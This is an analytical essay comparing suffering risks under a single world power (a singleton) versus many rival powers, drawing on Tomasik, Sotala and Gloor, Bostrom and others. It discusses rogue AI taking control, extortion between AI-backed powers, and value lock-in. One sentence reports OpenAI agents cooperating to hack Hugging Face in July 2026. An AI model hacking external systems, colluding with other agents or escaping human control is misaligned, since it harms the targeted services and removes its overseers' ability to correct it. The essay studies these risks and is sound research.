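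Assadi's evidence on coordination is mixed. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along by one spot each day. They enforced these rules without an outside authority. Treaty-enforcing machines like those MacAskill describes would require each state to trust the other's engineering. In a 2015 contest, programmers had to write innocent-looking software for nuclear inspections that would secretly cheat. The winning program could be made to accept an object with very little fissile material as a genuine warhead, so a state could get credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

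Assadi multiplies the result by the chance that humans neither go extinct nor lose control to AI first. A 20% chance of either would reduce a result of 12.5% to 10%.

The method can also use the estimates above. If Tomasik's "singleton of some sort" covers both a world government and very strong coordination, his estimate leaves a 28% chance of a world with neither. With even odds on strong defence in that world, the bound on the chance of an evolutionary future is 14%. Stafforini's 60% gives a bound of 20%. A low chance of an evolutionary future doesn't imply a high chance of a singleton, because it could come from strong defences instead.

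### How much weight the estimates deserve

These figures are weak evidence, partly because they come from a small group of people who have influenced each other. Tomasik and Stafforini gave their percentages for an eventual singleton in response to the same proposition, and Anthis modelled a list partly on theirs. Caplan's 5% appears in a chapter he wrote for a book that Bostrom co-edited. MacAskill considers *AGI and Lock-in* the best discussion of its subject, and Assadi thanks Finnveden, who co-wrote it, for comments. If the arguments they share are wrong, most of the estimates are wrong too. People who think a singleton is absurd are also less likely to publish a probability for one.

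Nobody has a track record on such questions. Forecasters can improve by learning how their predictions turned out, but nobody who makes a claim about the next thousand years today will learn the outcome in time to benefit. The forecasts behind the estimates can also change quickly. Anthis's median date for AGI moved from 2062 in early 2022 to 2032 by March 2026. Over part of that period, Anthis raised the probability of a single leading superintelligence from 65% to 75%, citing shorter timelines.

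The estimates show that several people who have thought about the subject consider a singleton more likely than not. They aren't precise enough to support fine distinctions, such as between 60% and 72%, and none of them covers the probability of a singleton that keeps its values for millions of years.

### Multiplying formation by stability

A reader can still combine a chance of formation with a chance of stability. The inputs below are invented for illustration. Formation means a singleton forms within 200 years, soon enough for much of today's influence to survive until then. Stability means it then keeps its values for at least a million years.

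| Reader | Formation | Stability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Middle | 35% | 20% | 7% |
| Confident | 70% | 60% | 42% |

The result depends most on the estimate for stability. If the middle reader keeps 20% for stability and uses the other readers' figures for formation, the result ranges from 2% to 14%. If that reader keeps 35% for formation and uses the other readers' figures for stability, it ranges from 0.35% to 21%.

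This follows from the wider range for stability, which reflects how little anyone knows about it. The record of past governments cannot narrow that range. If a singleton had a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of ending each year, which is low by historical standards, its chance of lasting a million years would be effectively zero. Even the sceptic's 1% would require a constant yearly chance of about 1 in 217,000. So any reader who gives stability a noticeable probability is relying on the engineering arguments, and their estimate mostly reflects how much they trust those arguments. Forethought's 20% for trillion-year stability helps little because it concerns only whether such a society is possible.

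Even a small probability can matter to someone who judges early work by the expected duration of its influence. If the singleton preserves early influence, the sceptical reader's 0.1% adds at least 1,000 years to that expected duration, and the middle reader's 7% adds at least 70,000.

These years have value only if the influence is good, and Tomasik is unsure that it would be. On his website, Reducing Suffering, he gives a 58% chance that the Foundational Research Institute, a group set up to reduce future suffering, reduces net suffering in the far future. If the other 42% were all harm, and the possible harm were as large as the possible benefit, the expected gain would be 16% of the gain from a certain benefit. He gives the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good, a 50% chance of reducing net suffering. Even if the movement cared only about suffering,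 he thinks he might go no higher than 60% to 65%, because long-run effects are hard to predict.

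## Scenario analyses of suffering under one power and under many

People who agree that a singleton could form and last may still disagree about whether it would contain more suffering than a world of rival powers. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that it could contain more or less. A superintelligence that became a singleton could prevent almost any outcome it disliked, including those that rivalry produces, but with the wrong goals it could itself cause suffering.

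"Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering" describes three kinds of bad outcome. In an "astronomical suffering outcome", the suffering of a fraction of the population at some point exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a "net suffering outcome", mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones at some point. In a "pan-generational net suffering outcome", mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones over the whole of time. A classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering equally, might accept the first two if they led to greater happiness later. Someone with a suffering-focused ethics would usually reject all three, so the two can reach different conclusions when they compare one power with many.

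### Threats and wars between AI-backed powers

A power that cares about suffering is open to a threat that would not work on an indifferent one. Suppose power A wants to prevent suffering, and power B threatens to create a billion minds in agony unless A hands over some territory. If A refuses, B may carry out the threat to make its next one believable. Suppose the territory is worth 100 units to B and creating the minds uses 1 unit of its resources. If A gives in only 1% of the time, B still gains on average, and it creates the minds the other 99% of the time.

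AI could make such threats easier to believe. Two AI systems that could inspect each other's code might be able to prove what they would do in a given situation. That would help rivals make binding treaties, as MacAskill hopes, but it would also help B show that it was not bluffing.

DiGiovanni calls s-risks that an agent causes on purpose "agential". *CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, ranks several agential s-risks among the largest s-risks in expectation. It proposes designing advanced AI systems to be more cooperative, which would benefit almost everyone, not only people focused on suffering.

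One proposal is a "surrogate goal". An AI system that cares about suffering would commit itself to treating threats of some harmless loss, such as the destruction of a metal sphere, as seriously as threats to create suffering minds. An agent trying to extort the system could then gain as much by threatening the sphere, and if negotiations failed, only the sphere would be lost. The scheme fails if that agent doesn't believe the system minds losing the sphere.

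More cooperation between AI systems does not always reduce conflict. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated with one another, which made them more dangerous to an outsider. Designers would need systems that also reach peaceful terms with outsiders.

Extortion makes success risky for altruists in a multipolar world. One of Sotala and Gloor's proposals is a "fallback goal", a simple and modest goal that an AI system would adopt if its main goal failed certain safety checks. They warn against making this goal the reduction of suffering while other superintelligences exist, because those systems could then create suffering to coerce it. A country that altruists have won over could be coerced in the same way. Gaining influence over one power among ten is a safer bet than trying to influence a singleton, but it might give the other nine a reason to create suffering that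 they would otherwise have no use for.

A secure singleton would largely remove this source, since only an alien civilisation could still threaten it. But the contest to become the singleton might be the most dangerous time, because the losers would lose permanently. The deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025 depends on rivals threatening to sabotage one another's AI projects during that contest. A singleton formed by treaty would avoid much of this danger.

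The Cold War is the nearest precedent. Two powers threatened each other with mass killing for decades, and neither launched a nuclear attack on the other, so threats can persist without anyone carrying them out. However, a nuclear attack could have provoked a response that destroyed the attacker. A power that created suffering minds on its own computers would risk much less, unless the victim could retaliate.

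### Digital workers in a competitive economy

Digital workers could suffer even if nobody wanted to threaten or hurt them. A company could copy its most productive worker a million times, and its competitors would have to match its output. Whatever state of mind made workers most productive would then spread through the economy. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a world where most minds are uploaded human brains that work constantly. He points out that anxious or unhappy minds might be more productive than happy ones.

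Hanson is more optimistic. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he expects uploaded minds to work most of the time but to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that this depends on economic pressure happening to favor well-being, and that Hanson gives no reason to expect a happy future if it doesn't.

They also doubt that rivals would fix the problem by themselves. Nearly everyone would gain if all countries halved their armies and spent the money on roads and railways, but no country wants to go first. A rule that gave digital workers rest or freedom from pain would face the same difficulty if it raised costs. A firm or country that adopted it alone would shrink relative to the others, just as a compassionate group's share of resources shrinks when it grows more slowly than its rivals.

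History gives some support to this worry. Better ships made the Atlantic slave trade possible, and traders sent nearly 12 million Africans into slavery. The production of cheap meat has similarly harmed animals. In both cases, new technology made it profitable to use sentient beings on a much larger scale, and competition gave each producer a reason to continue.

However, competition can remove suffering when a painless method is cheaper. Sotala and Gloor discuss an argument by Ben West that people who cause harm are mostly "not evil, just lazy". Machines reduced the demand for forced labour, and meat grown from cells could eventually reduce the demand for factory farming. If insentient software were the cheapest worker, competitors would use it even if they didn't care about welfare. How much competitive pressure matters therefore depends on whether pain makes a digital worker better at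 its job, which nobody knows.

Sotala and Gloor are pessimistic about undirected change for two reasons. Many things have to go right for a life to go well, so a random change is more likely to harm than to help. Bad events also tend to affect people for longer than good ones. On average, well-being never fully recovers from disability, widowhood or divorce, while the gains from marriage or a new job almost disappear. However, a study found that people in Calcutta's slums were more satisfied with their lives than their conditions would suggest. Sotala and Gloor note that life satisfaction is different from the absence of negative feelings. Digital minds need not share these tendencies. The philosopher David Pearce suggests that designers could build minds that respond to different degrees of pleasure and never suffer.

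Because a singleton has no rivals, it could set a minimum standard of welfare for every digital worker without falling behind. This removes the competitive pressure to mistreat workers but gives the ruler no reason to protect them. Workers would also have nowhere to escape to, whereas a mistreated worker in a multipolar world might reach a kinder country. Unification probably reduces suffering from the mistreatment of digital workers, though the gain depends on the ruler spending at least a little on their welfare.

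### By-products of a single goal

A singleton that does not care about suffering could cause it while pursuing another goal, as in Althaus and Gloor's example of an AI that builds worker robots and simulations across a galaxy. Sotala and Gloor explain why those robots might feel pain. Evolution produced pain to guide behaviour, which suggests that pain may be the simplest way to do so, and a superintelligence that needed workers to avoid damage might use it too. The superintelligence would also lack the evolutionary reasons people have for empathy, such as the need to cooperate with equals.

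The workers might feel little pleasure to offset their pain. One psychological theory holds that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as fleeing or attacking, whereas joy leads to play, which builds general skills and friendships. A ruler in a command economy would want workers to avoid danger, but it would supply their resources itself and might not want them to become more independent. It could therefore build workers that have negative emotions but not positive ones.

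A singleton might also know that suffering is bad and create it anyway. Bostrom has estimated that each second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. Suppose a classical utilitarian superintelligence took that figure literally, and robots that don't suffer took one day longer to design than robots that do. Waiting for them would lose nearly 10¹⁹ potential lives, so the superintelligence would launch the robots that suffer unless their suffering outweighed that loss.

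In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), Tomasik is less sure that such a world would contain many minds in pain. He compares the robots of an AI outside human control to an ecosystem without competition, where there would be no predators, parasites or hunger. Once the AI had built its factories, simple machines could run most of them, with a few intelligent supervisors. But an intelligent robot might still be distressed when it failed at its task, even if its designer had removed physical pain.

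Tomasik gives made-up scores, in arbitrary units, to the suffering a typical rogue AI might cause and the suffering under an AI based on human values. Negative numbers mean more suffering.

| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Robot workers and parts of software that can suffer | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme projects that people would consider crazy | −10 | Not scored |
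| Simulations that people value for their own sake | Not scored | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | Not scored | −15 |
| Wild animals, real and simulated | Not scored | −3.2 |
| Unforeseen ways to enlarge the physical universe | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | Not scored | +50 |
| Sum | −210 | −228 |

In Tomasik's analysis, a singleton with human values does not do clearly better than a rogue AI. People have more empathy than a typical rogue AI would, so Tomasik expects them to experiment more gently. But they also want large numbers of conscious simulations, such as video games and virtual societies, and some of these might contain horrific experiences. Without the three entries for unforeseen discoveries, the sums are −110 for the rogue AI and −208 for the human-inspired one. Tomasik says his analysis has huge error bars, so the small gap in the table is not meaningful.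 The scores are most useful as a warning that a future under a singleton with human values could still contain a great deal of suffering.

The worst results might come from values that are nearly right. An AI that wants only paperclips has no reason to create flawed copies of people, but an AI with roughly human values might. Sotala and Gloor discuss what Bostrom calls "flawed realisation", in which an AI learns most human values but makes a mistake that changes the outcome drastically. Some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared that it caused improper dreams, and an AI that learned from such views might treat propriety as more important than pain. Tomasik thinks this risk is greatest when safety research has advanced far enough to give an AI roughly human goals but not far enough to keep people in control of it.

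If an AI contains a complete description of what people value, a tiny error, such as one changed sign, might also make it pursue the opposite. Yudkowsky has suggested never giving an AI such a description, so that it would lack the information to work out what people consider worse than death. This safeguard would matter most for a singleton, since nobody else could stop it.

### One set of values or several

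The number of powers affects how widely one bad goal spreads. Suppose that any power has a 30% chance of being indifferent to suffering, and that each power's values are independent of the others'. Indifferent powers would still control 30% of the world's resources on average, whether there is one power or ten equal ones.

| | One power | Ten equal powers |
|---|---|---|
| Average share under indifferent rule | 30% | 30% |
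| Chance that some part is under indifferent rule | 30% | 97% |
| Chance that all of it is under indifferent rule | 30% | About 1 in 170,000 |

If suffering rises in proportion to the resources that indifferent rulers hold, the expected amount is the same under one power as under ten. If a tenth of the resources is enough for an astronomical suffering outcome, such an outcome is almost certain under ten powers, while a single power has a 70% chance of avoiding it. A singleton is much more likely to produce a world in which nobody protects the victims. The ten powers would be more alike if they copied one another's AI systems or adopted the same values under competitive pressure.

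Sotala and Gloor describe a different argument for many powers, by Carl Shulman. An advanced civilisation might build computers that produce as much pleasure as possible from each unit of energy, and another might build the equivalent for suffering. If pleasure and suffering take the same energy to produce, even a weak preference for kindness would make the total positive. On this view, unhappiness is unlikely to outweigh happiness unless an uncaring singleton stops anyone from building the pleasure machines. People who think that pleasure cannot make up for torture will find little comfort in this argument. It also allows that some powers might build the suffering machines, perhaps for extortion.

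### Minds that keep a singleton stable

The resets and tests that might keep a singleton's values fixed could cause suffering of their own. Forethought acknowledges that if these methods harm AI systems, a stable institution might itself be a moral catastrophe.

The number of minds involved depends on the task. An institution that put one difficult question a day to fifteen fresh copies of its founders' minds, then shut them down, would start about 5.5 billion copies over a million years. For comparison, Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012 alone. Testing could involve far more minds. It takes 3 million runs to be confident that one kind of AI worker fails less than once in a million runs. An institution that retested a million kinds once a year to that standard would need 3 trillion runs a year, over 40 times the number of animals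 in that estimate.

What happens in those runs matters as much as their number. A simulated emergency is informative only if the system responds as it would to a real one, so a system that could feel fear might have to feel it in the test. A reset would erase the memory of the fear, but the system would still have felt it. Whether a reset is more like forgetting a day or more like dying would depend on how much the system had learned and what it cared about.

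Forethought adds that harm to an artificial mind might differ greatly from harm to a person, and designers might be able to build systems that these methods would not hurt. This is more plausible for a singleton than for a power in a race, because a singleton whose rulers cared could take decades to look for harmless methods.

Competing powers would test and reset their systems too, since a disloyal AI army would be dangerous to any of them. Each would probably repeat tests that its rivals had already done in secret. They would also have less time to design painless methods, though they might not need such extreme reliability, because most would not be trying to keep their values fixed for millions of years. Unification could therefore increase or reduce this kind of suffering. A singleton with fixed values might keep testing and resetting its systems for as long as those values stayed locked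 in.

### Deliberate cruelty

Technology could give cruel people far more power over their victims. Sotala and Gloor mention that Romans watched involuntary gladiator fights for entertainment, and that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo punished "impure thoughts" with rituals that amounted to torture. Many people still want criminals to suffer severely. With advanced technology, a state could keep prisoners alive indefinitely to punish them, or a sadist could repeatedly injure and heal a victim.

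Games might produce more victims than prisons. A player in an ordinary computer game can kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents, which feel nothing. If future opponents were sentient, a billion players who each killed a thousand of them would kill a trillion in total. Most of the players could do this without being sadists, because they might not believe that the characters were conscious.

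A singleton could ban cruel practices everywhere, while in a world of many powers, at least one place would probably allow them. But a singleton could also protect cruelty by law. Sotala and Gloor imagine that the creators of the first superintelligence tell it to give every living person a planet or galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. If each of 8.2 billion people received a planet and only one in a thousand used it for cruelty, there would be victims on about 8 million planets, even though the singleton had followed its instructions.

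A cruel singleton would be worse than a cruel country in one way, because nobody outside could intervene. Foreign armies ended Hitler's rule after 12 years. Rivals can do this only if conquest remains possible, so in a multipolar world with very strong defences, a cruel power's victims would have little more hope of rescue than a cruel singleton's. In either case the outcome depends on how likely rulers are to be cruel or to tolerate cruelty.

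### Wild animals and simulations in space

Settlers might turn other planets into copies of Earth, where animals would also starve, catch parasites and be eaten. Copying today's world exactly onto many planets would create vastly more suffering than Earth contains now, even if people became no crueller.

Simulations could have the same effect without any living animals. A superintelligence might simulate the evolution of life to estimate how often other civilisations arise and whether it is likely to meet one. Tomasik argues in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that simulating a planet in full physical detail would probably take a computer larger than the planet, so even an AI with billions of planets could simulate at most billions of worlds that way. Simpler simulations could be much more numerous. Whether anyone suffered in them would depend on how closely they modelled animals'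 brains, and a simulation of climate and geography alone would probably contain no suffering.

A singleton could forbid settlers to spread wild animals and could share the results of one simulation with everyone, whereas rival powers would be more likely to repeat each other's experiments. Rivals might also simulate one another's leaders to predict their decisions, which a singleton would have less reason to do. In a race to colonize space like the one Hanson describes, anyone involved would have little opportunity to consider animals.

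However, Tomasik thinks a singleton would be much less likely to go extinct than a group of competitors, because it would study the dangers of a new technology before using it. He would prefer that nobody succeeded in settling space, since settlement would probably multiply suffering astronomically. If a singleton had a 90% chance of surviving long enough to settle space and a multipolar world had a 60% chance, the singleton would have to cause a third less suffering around each star for the expected total to be the same.

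This argument shows that a safer singleton could increase suffering even if it treated each being slightly better than its rivals would have. It does not mean that people focused on suffering should pursue war or extinction. Almost every other moral view would reject that goal, and a failed attempt could leave a damaged civilisation that later settled space with worse values.

### Which world is worse

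These sources could also make one another worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, by Tobias Baumann, discusses four conditions that make astronomical suffering more likely: advanced technology, a lack of concern about preventing suffering, political polarisation and inadequate security. Baumann guesses that a world with all four is more than four times as bad as a world with one, because a society that otherwise functions well can partly compensate for a single problem.

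Baumann describes a society with advanced technology, good security and a fair compromise between different values, but few people who care about suffering. He thinks even a little concern could achieve a lot there. For instance, if 5% of the population cared strongly about digital minds and protecting them cost 1% of output, the other 95% might agree to it in return for something they wanted.

A singleton would improve security almost by definition, but it would not make people more concerned about suffering. Its effect on polarisation would depend on how it formed. A treaty between rivals might produce the fair compromise that Baumann describes, while a coup or conquest would only silence the losing side. By his reasoning, a singleton formed by treaty should be much safer than one imposed by a small group through force, even if both were equally stable.

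*The Polarity Problem* argues that worlds with many powers are likely to be safer for humanity than worlds with one. It holds that a single power is likely to emerge if the first power-seeking AI system grows fast enough to overcome the second before the second can defend itself. Nobody could correct a singleton that formed this way, and no human would have agreed to its rule. Its goals would matter a great deal, but the winner of such a race would have had little reason to take care over them.

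The case for one power is strongest when its goals are good, because it could then end extortion, exploitation and cruelty at once. Sotala and Gloor make this argument for using superintelligence to prevent suffering. Having many powers is easiest to defend when nobody can be confident that a single power's goals would be good, since rivals may limit the damage from any one mistake. The two arguments partly concern different victims. A balance of power might keep humans safe for a long time while each power used sentient software as it liked.

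*Superintelligence 17*, a reading guide to part of Bostrom's book, explains that predicting a multipolar world requires knowing how the agents would interact as well as what each of them wants. Two powers that both dislike suffering could still cause a great deal of it if they misjudged each other in a crisis.

| Source of suffering | One power | Several powers | Effect of unification |
|---|---|---|---|
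| Threats and war | Almost none once its rule is secure, unless it meets aliens | Likely to be worst when some powers care about suffering and others exploit this | Reduces it, after a dangerous transition |
| Digital workers | The ruler can afford to protect them but may not | Competition discourages protection that costs money | Probably reduces it |
| By-products of a goal | One bad goal affects everything | Some powers are likely to have bad goals, but probably not all | Leaves the average unchanged and makes the extremes more likely |
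| Testing and resetting AI minds | May continue for millions of years, but with time to find harmless methods | Repeated by each power, often in a hurry | Unclear |
| Deliberate cruelty | Banned everywhere or protected everywhere | Probably allowed somewhere, with some chance of rescue | Depends on the ruler |
| Wild animals and simulations in space | Settlement is more likely to succeed, but one ruler can regulate it | Less regulation and more repetition, but a greater chance of extinction first | Unclear |

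Every cell under "One power" and "Effect of unification" rests on argument alone, because no singleton has ever existed. Under "Several powers", the cells on by-products, AI minds and space also rest on argument alone. The other three have some historical support: the Cold War for threats, slavery and factory farming for workers, and the defeat of cruel regimes for rescue. Those cases involved humans and animals, so applying them to digital minds also requires assuming that such minds can suffer.

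## The risk of locking in indifference to suffering

Stability preserves whatever values a singleton holds. The stored copies, majority votes and resets that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe would protect a ruler's indifference to suffering as well as they would protect compassion. Evidence that a singleton could last a million years makes its values more important, but is no reason to expect them to be good.

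Suppose that a world under a singleton would contain 10 more units of suffering each year than a world of competing powers. That adds up to 10,000 units over 1,000 years and 10 million over a million years. A more stable singleton would last longer, so the loss would be larger. If an altruist thinks the singleton is as likely to be 10 units better as 10 units worse, the expected difference is zero, however long the singleton lasts.

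This symmetry does not refute the claim that early influence on a singleton's values would last. The danger of an indifferent singleton makes such influence more valuable, because there is more suffering to prevent. The worry applies to people who welcome a singleton, or help to create one, on the grounds that it would make their work last.

### Corrections that a singleton would lack

In his note on singletons, Bostrom lists ways other states limit the damage when one state goes wrong. If it stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, competitors may overtake it. Other states may invade or intervene, and some of its people may leave. Inventions from abroad may eventually reach it, and more flourishing societies may inspire reform or revolution. Several of these happened to East Germany in 1989, when many citizens left for the richer West and crowds at home demanded change. None of them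 could happen to a bad singleton, because there would be no other states.

These corrections have mostly helped people. Farm animals can't emigrate, no country has gone to war to free another's farm animals, and cheap meat gives a country an advantage over its competitors. The closest precedent for outside help is Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, in which its navy seized other countries' slave ships, but those victims were human, and British campaigners had spent decades arguing for them. Unification would therefore remove a great deal of protection from persecuted people but much less from animals or digital minds.

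The example of other societies is probably the most important correction for beings who can't speak for themselves, since campaigners can point to a country that has banned a cruel practice without becoming worse off. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies and regions. An indifferent singleton would have little reason to do so, but it might also have little reason to stop one region from treating animals better if the ruler lost nothing by it.

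### How likely indifference is

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a singleton would care about suffering, and the evidence is indirect. People's present behaviour suggests concern is common but weak. Most people dislike seeing an animal in pain, yet they buy factory-farmed products, largely because they are cheap. A singleton with ordinary people's values would probably object to cruelty in principle but tolerate a vast amount of it for small savings.

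Cruelty can decline without anyone caring more about suffering if the painless method is cheaper. In a discussion under a post on Carl Shulman's blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), one participant expects the long trend against cruelty to continue, helped by lab-grown meat. Future games might use "perfect actor" programs, which could enjoy producing the appearance of pain. Another participant reports that most people they had discussed the subject with were frustratingly indifferent to suffering that space settlement might cause indirectly, which could be true even if the first participant's prediction is right.

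The people who end up in charge may care less than average about suffering. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) examines leaders with strongly elevated "Dark Tetrad" traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy (which includes callousness and a lack of guilt) and sadism. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and had their deaths filmed. According to his minister Albert Speer, Hitler watched the film again and again. Althaus and Baumann think that people with such traits may be overrepresented among political, military and business leaders, partly because they are often obsessed with power.

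In his Forethought essay on persistence, MacAskill applies the same reasoning to a future world dictator, who he thinks is more likely than an average person to have these traits and, for example, to torture enemies for entertainment. Althaus and Baumann similarly argue that if a dictator gained permanent control of Earth, nobody would be left to keep any sadism in check. A founder's callousness might also outlast the founder if the regime stored the founder's mind and used it as the final judge of hard cases.

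This evidence has several weaknesses, most of which Althaus and Baumann acknowledge. Historians may look harder for cruel traits in leaders who did great harm and overlook them in leaders who did good. Political instability and extreme ideologies may matter more than anyone's personality. Some people who rose to power in autocratic regimes, such as Marcus Aurelius, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and Mikhail Gorbachev, adopted relatively beneficial policies. Althaus and Baumann call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen broad conditions such as international conflict and public trust "fairly weak".

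It would also be hard to screen such people out. Most tests for these traits are interviews or questionnaires, and an intelligent person can lie in both. Those with good self-control have no reason to see a therapist and rarely go to prison, so the most dangerous individuals are likely to go undiagnosed. Althaus and Baumann suggest developing measures that people cannot manipulate, such as interviews with their former colleagues.

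Competition may also favour rulers, or whole societies, that don't care about suffering. In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023), Jim Buhler extends Hanson's idea that races through space select for whatever values produce the fastest expansion. Buhler thinks selection would be much stronger among groups within a civilisation than between civilisations, because it has far more room to work there. It might also be stronger than people expect, he argues, because advanced AI could speed it up and because people today have an unusual freedom to believe almost anything, which agents competing in an expansionist civilisation would probably lose.

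Buhler writes that his claims seem to support the conclusion that the most powerful civilisations do not care much about suffering, but he is unsure how strong the effect is. One reader guesses that it is fairly weak within our own civilisation, because the people trying to control AGI seem more inclined than average to expand, but not drastically.

The main argument for a weak effect comes from a post by Shulman. He imagines a race between the Eudaimonians, who want to fill the stars with happy lives, and the Locusts, who only want to expand. The Eudaimonians can race as hard as the Locusts and wait until they arrive to create happy lives. On the way, they only have to carry instructions for doing so, which might add a billionth to the data on each spacecraft and slow it by a trillionth. After 10 billion light years, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind. The expansion of the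 universe limits how many galaxies they can reach, so the delay could not keep growing forever. One commenter objects that this plan requires a lot of foresight and self-control. The reply is that programming self-control into a spacecraft is a different problem from finding a patient human.

Waiting works less well for preventing suffering than for creating happiness, because a civilisation can create happy lives later but can't undo pain that its workers felt during the race. Another reader of Buhler's essay describes the worst case, in which the most advanced technology can't be developed without creating software that suffers. Civilisations that refused to create it would then lose to those that did. If such software isn't necessary, waiting might add little to the total suffering, because most suffering would probably occur in the long period after settlement.

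Buhler's argument gives altruists a reason to prefer a singleton that forms early. Such a singleton would stop selection within the civilisation while some concern for suffering remained, whereas a long period of competition might remove that concern first. However, the concern that remained would be that of the singleton's founders.

Keeping humans in control of AI might not help much either. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding objects to the common assumption that human control would be good and loss of control to AI would be bad. He thinks it is unclear which carries the greater risk of astronomical suffering, and cites Tomasik's 52% probability that AGI under human control would lead to less suffering, in expectation, than AGI outside it. That figure compares expected suffering and is not the probability that humans or AI would care about suffering, but it suggests that human values alone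 are not much protection.

### Changing its values or changing whether it forms

Altruists could try to change which values a singleton would hold, or they could try to change whether one forms at all. Some made-up numbers show how differently these two aims behave. Suppose that total suffering would be 100 under an indifferent singleton, 5 under a concerned one and 60 in a multipolar world. If *c* is the chance that a singleton would be concerned, expected suffering under a singleton is:

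5c + 100(1 − c) = 100 − 95c

This is lower than 60 only if *c* is above (100 − 60)/(100 − 5), or about 42%. Someone who thinks the chance that a singleton would care about suffering is lower than this should hope that none forms, even though a concerned singleton would be by far the best outcome. The threshold depends heavily on how bad competition would be.

| Suffering in a multipolar world | Chance of concern above which a singleton is better |
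|---|---|
| 10 | 95% |
| 30 | 74% |
| 60 | 42% |
| 80 | 21% |
| 100 or more | 0% |

The last row covers people who think an indifferent ruler would be no worse than competing powers, perhaps because they expect rivals to threaten one another with torture. For them, any chance that a singleton would care about suffering is enough to make it the better outcome. Buhler's argument also favors a singleton, because if competition gradually removes concern for suffering, the multipolar figure rises and the threshold falls.

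A small chance of a sadistic ruler has the opposite effect. Suppose such a ruler would cause 1,000 units of suffering. If the chance of a sadist is 1%, the chance of concern has to exceed 52% for a singleton to have less expected suffering than the 60 units in a multipolar world. If the chance of a sadist is 5%, the threshold is 89%. Above about 5.5%, a singleton is worse on average even if every ruler who isn't a sadist would be concerned. Multipolar worlds may contain sadistic rulers too, but the example assumes that the 60 units already include the suffering they would cause.

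Work on values is much less sensitive to these guesses. Suppose the chance of a singleton is 35% and the chance that it would be concerned is 20%. Raising the chance of concern by one percentage point then lowers expected suffering by about 0.33, while raising the chance of a singleton by one point increases it by 0.21. If the chance of concern were 60%, raising the chance of a singleton by one point would lower expected suffering by 0.17, but raising the chance of concern would still lower it by about 0.33. With these numbers, promoting a singleton reduces suffering more per point than working on its values only if the chance of concern exceeds the chance of a singleton by more than 42 percentage points.

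Promoting a singleton could also change the odds that it would be concerned about suffering. If the chance of concern were 55% for a singleton formed by treaty and 15% for one formed by a coup, expected suffering would be about 48 under the first and 86 under the second. An altruist who campaigned for world unity in general, and so made both more likely, would need to know which kind the campaign had mostly encouraged, because the average over all possible singletons would not show the campaign's effect.

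Work on values is also risky, because values that are nearly right may be worse than indifference. Suppose that a botched attempt to make a singleton concerned would lead to suffering of 200. Trying to make an indifferent singleton concerned would then help only if the chance of botching it were below about 49%. That threshold is generous, but it would fall quickly if the botched outcome were much worse than 200.

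The example counts only suffering. In *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill estimates that bad things such as suffering should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things such as happiness. On that view, the 40 extra units of suffering under an indifferent singleton would be acceptable if it also created at least 160 to 400 extra units of happiness. Someone with a suffering-focused ethics would require far more happiness or reject any such trade. Two people could therefore agree on every figure in the example and still disagree about whether to promote a singleton.

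### Banning the worst suffering

Altruists might not need a singleton that cares about suffering if they could persuade an indifferent one to accept a few rules. Nearly every moral view condemns extreme suffering that serves no purpose, and a rich ruler would give up little by banning it. Parties to a treaty might also want a ban out of self-interest, since none could be sure that their own people, or digital copies of themselves, would never be victims.

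In the example, a ban that cut suffering under an indifferent singleton from 100 to 70 would lower the required chance of concern from 42% to 15%. If the ban cut suffering to 60 or less, a singleton would be at least as good as a multipolar world whatever its other values were. A modest rule that an indifferent singleton actually followed could therefore achieve as much as a large increase in the chance of a concerned one.

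The 1984 UN Convention against Torture shows the promise of this approach and its main weakness. More than 170 states have joined it, including many with very different moral traditions. Yet torture continues in a number of them, because no authority can make a state comply. A singleton could enforce the rule, but enforcement would not widen what the rule covers. The convention defines torture as severe pain inflicted intentionally, for a purpose such as obtaining a confession, with the involvement or consent of an official. This definition excludes factory farming, and it would exclude most of the suffering that an indifferent singleton caused as a by-product of its other goals.

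A broader ban would have to specify which minds it protects. If it protected only beings that the ruler recognised as able to suffer, an indifferent ruler could choose a theory of consciousness that excluded its own workforce. A stronger version would require the ruler to prove that a new kind of digital worker could not feel pain before making it in large numbers. Complying with this version would be much more expensive, so fewer parties would agree to it.

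MacAskill suggests in his essay on persistence that the whole world might at first commit only to some minimal moral norms, and that these could lead inevitably to a more thorough lock-in. A ban might expand in this way to protect more kinds of victim. But later rulers could also use the institutions that enforce it to lock in other values, and the list of protected beings might become fixed before anyone had thought about those it left out.

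### Bargaining among moral views

A singleton in which several groups share power might protect victims even if most of the groups were indifferent. People who care strongly about something can win support for it by offering concessions on matters they care less about. In Baumann's example, a 5% minority wins protection for digital minds this way. MacAskill observes that any dictatorship loses these gains from trade among moral views. He also thinks that extensive moral reflection becomes less likely under a dictator, who doesn't need to justify policies to anyone or hear opposing arguments.

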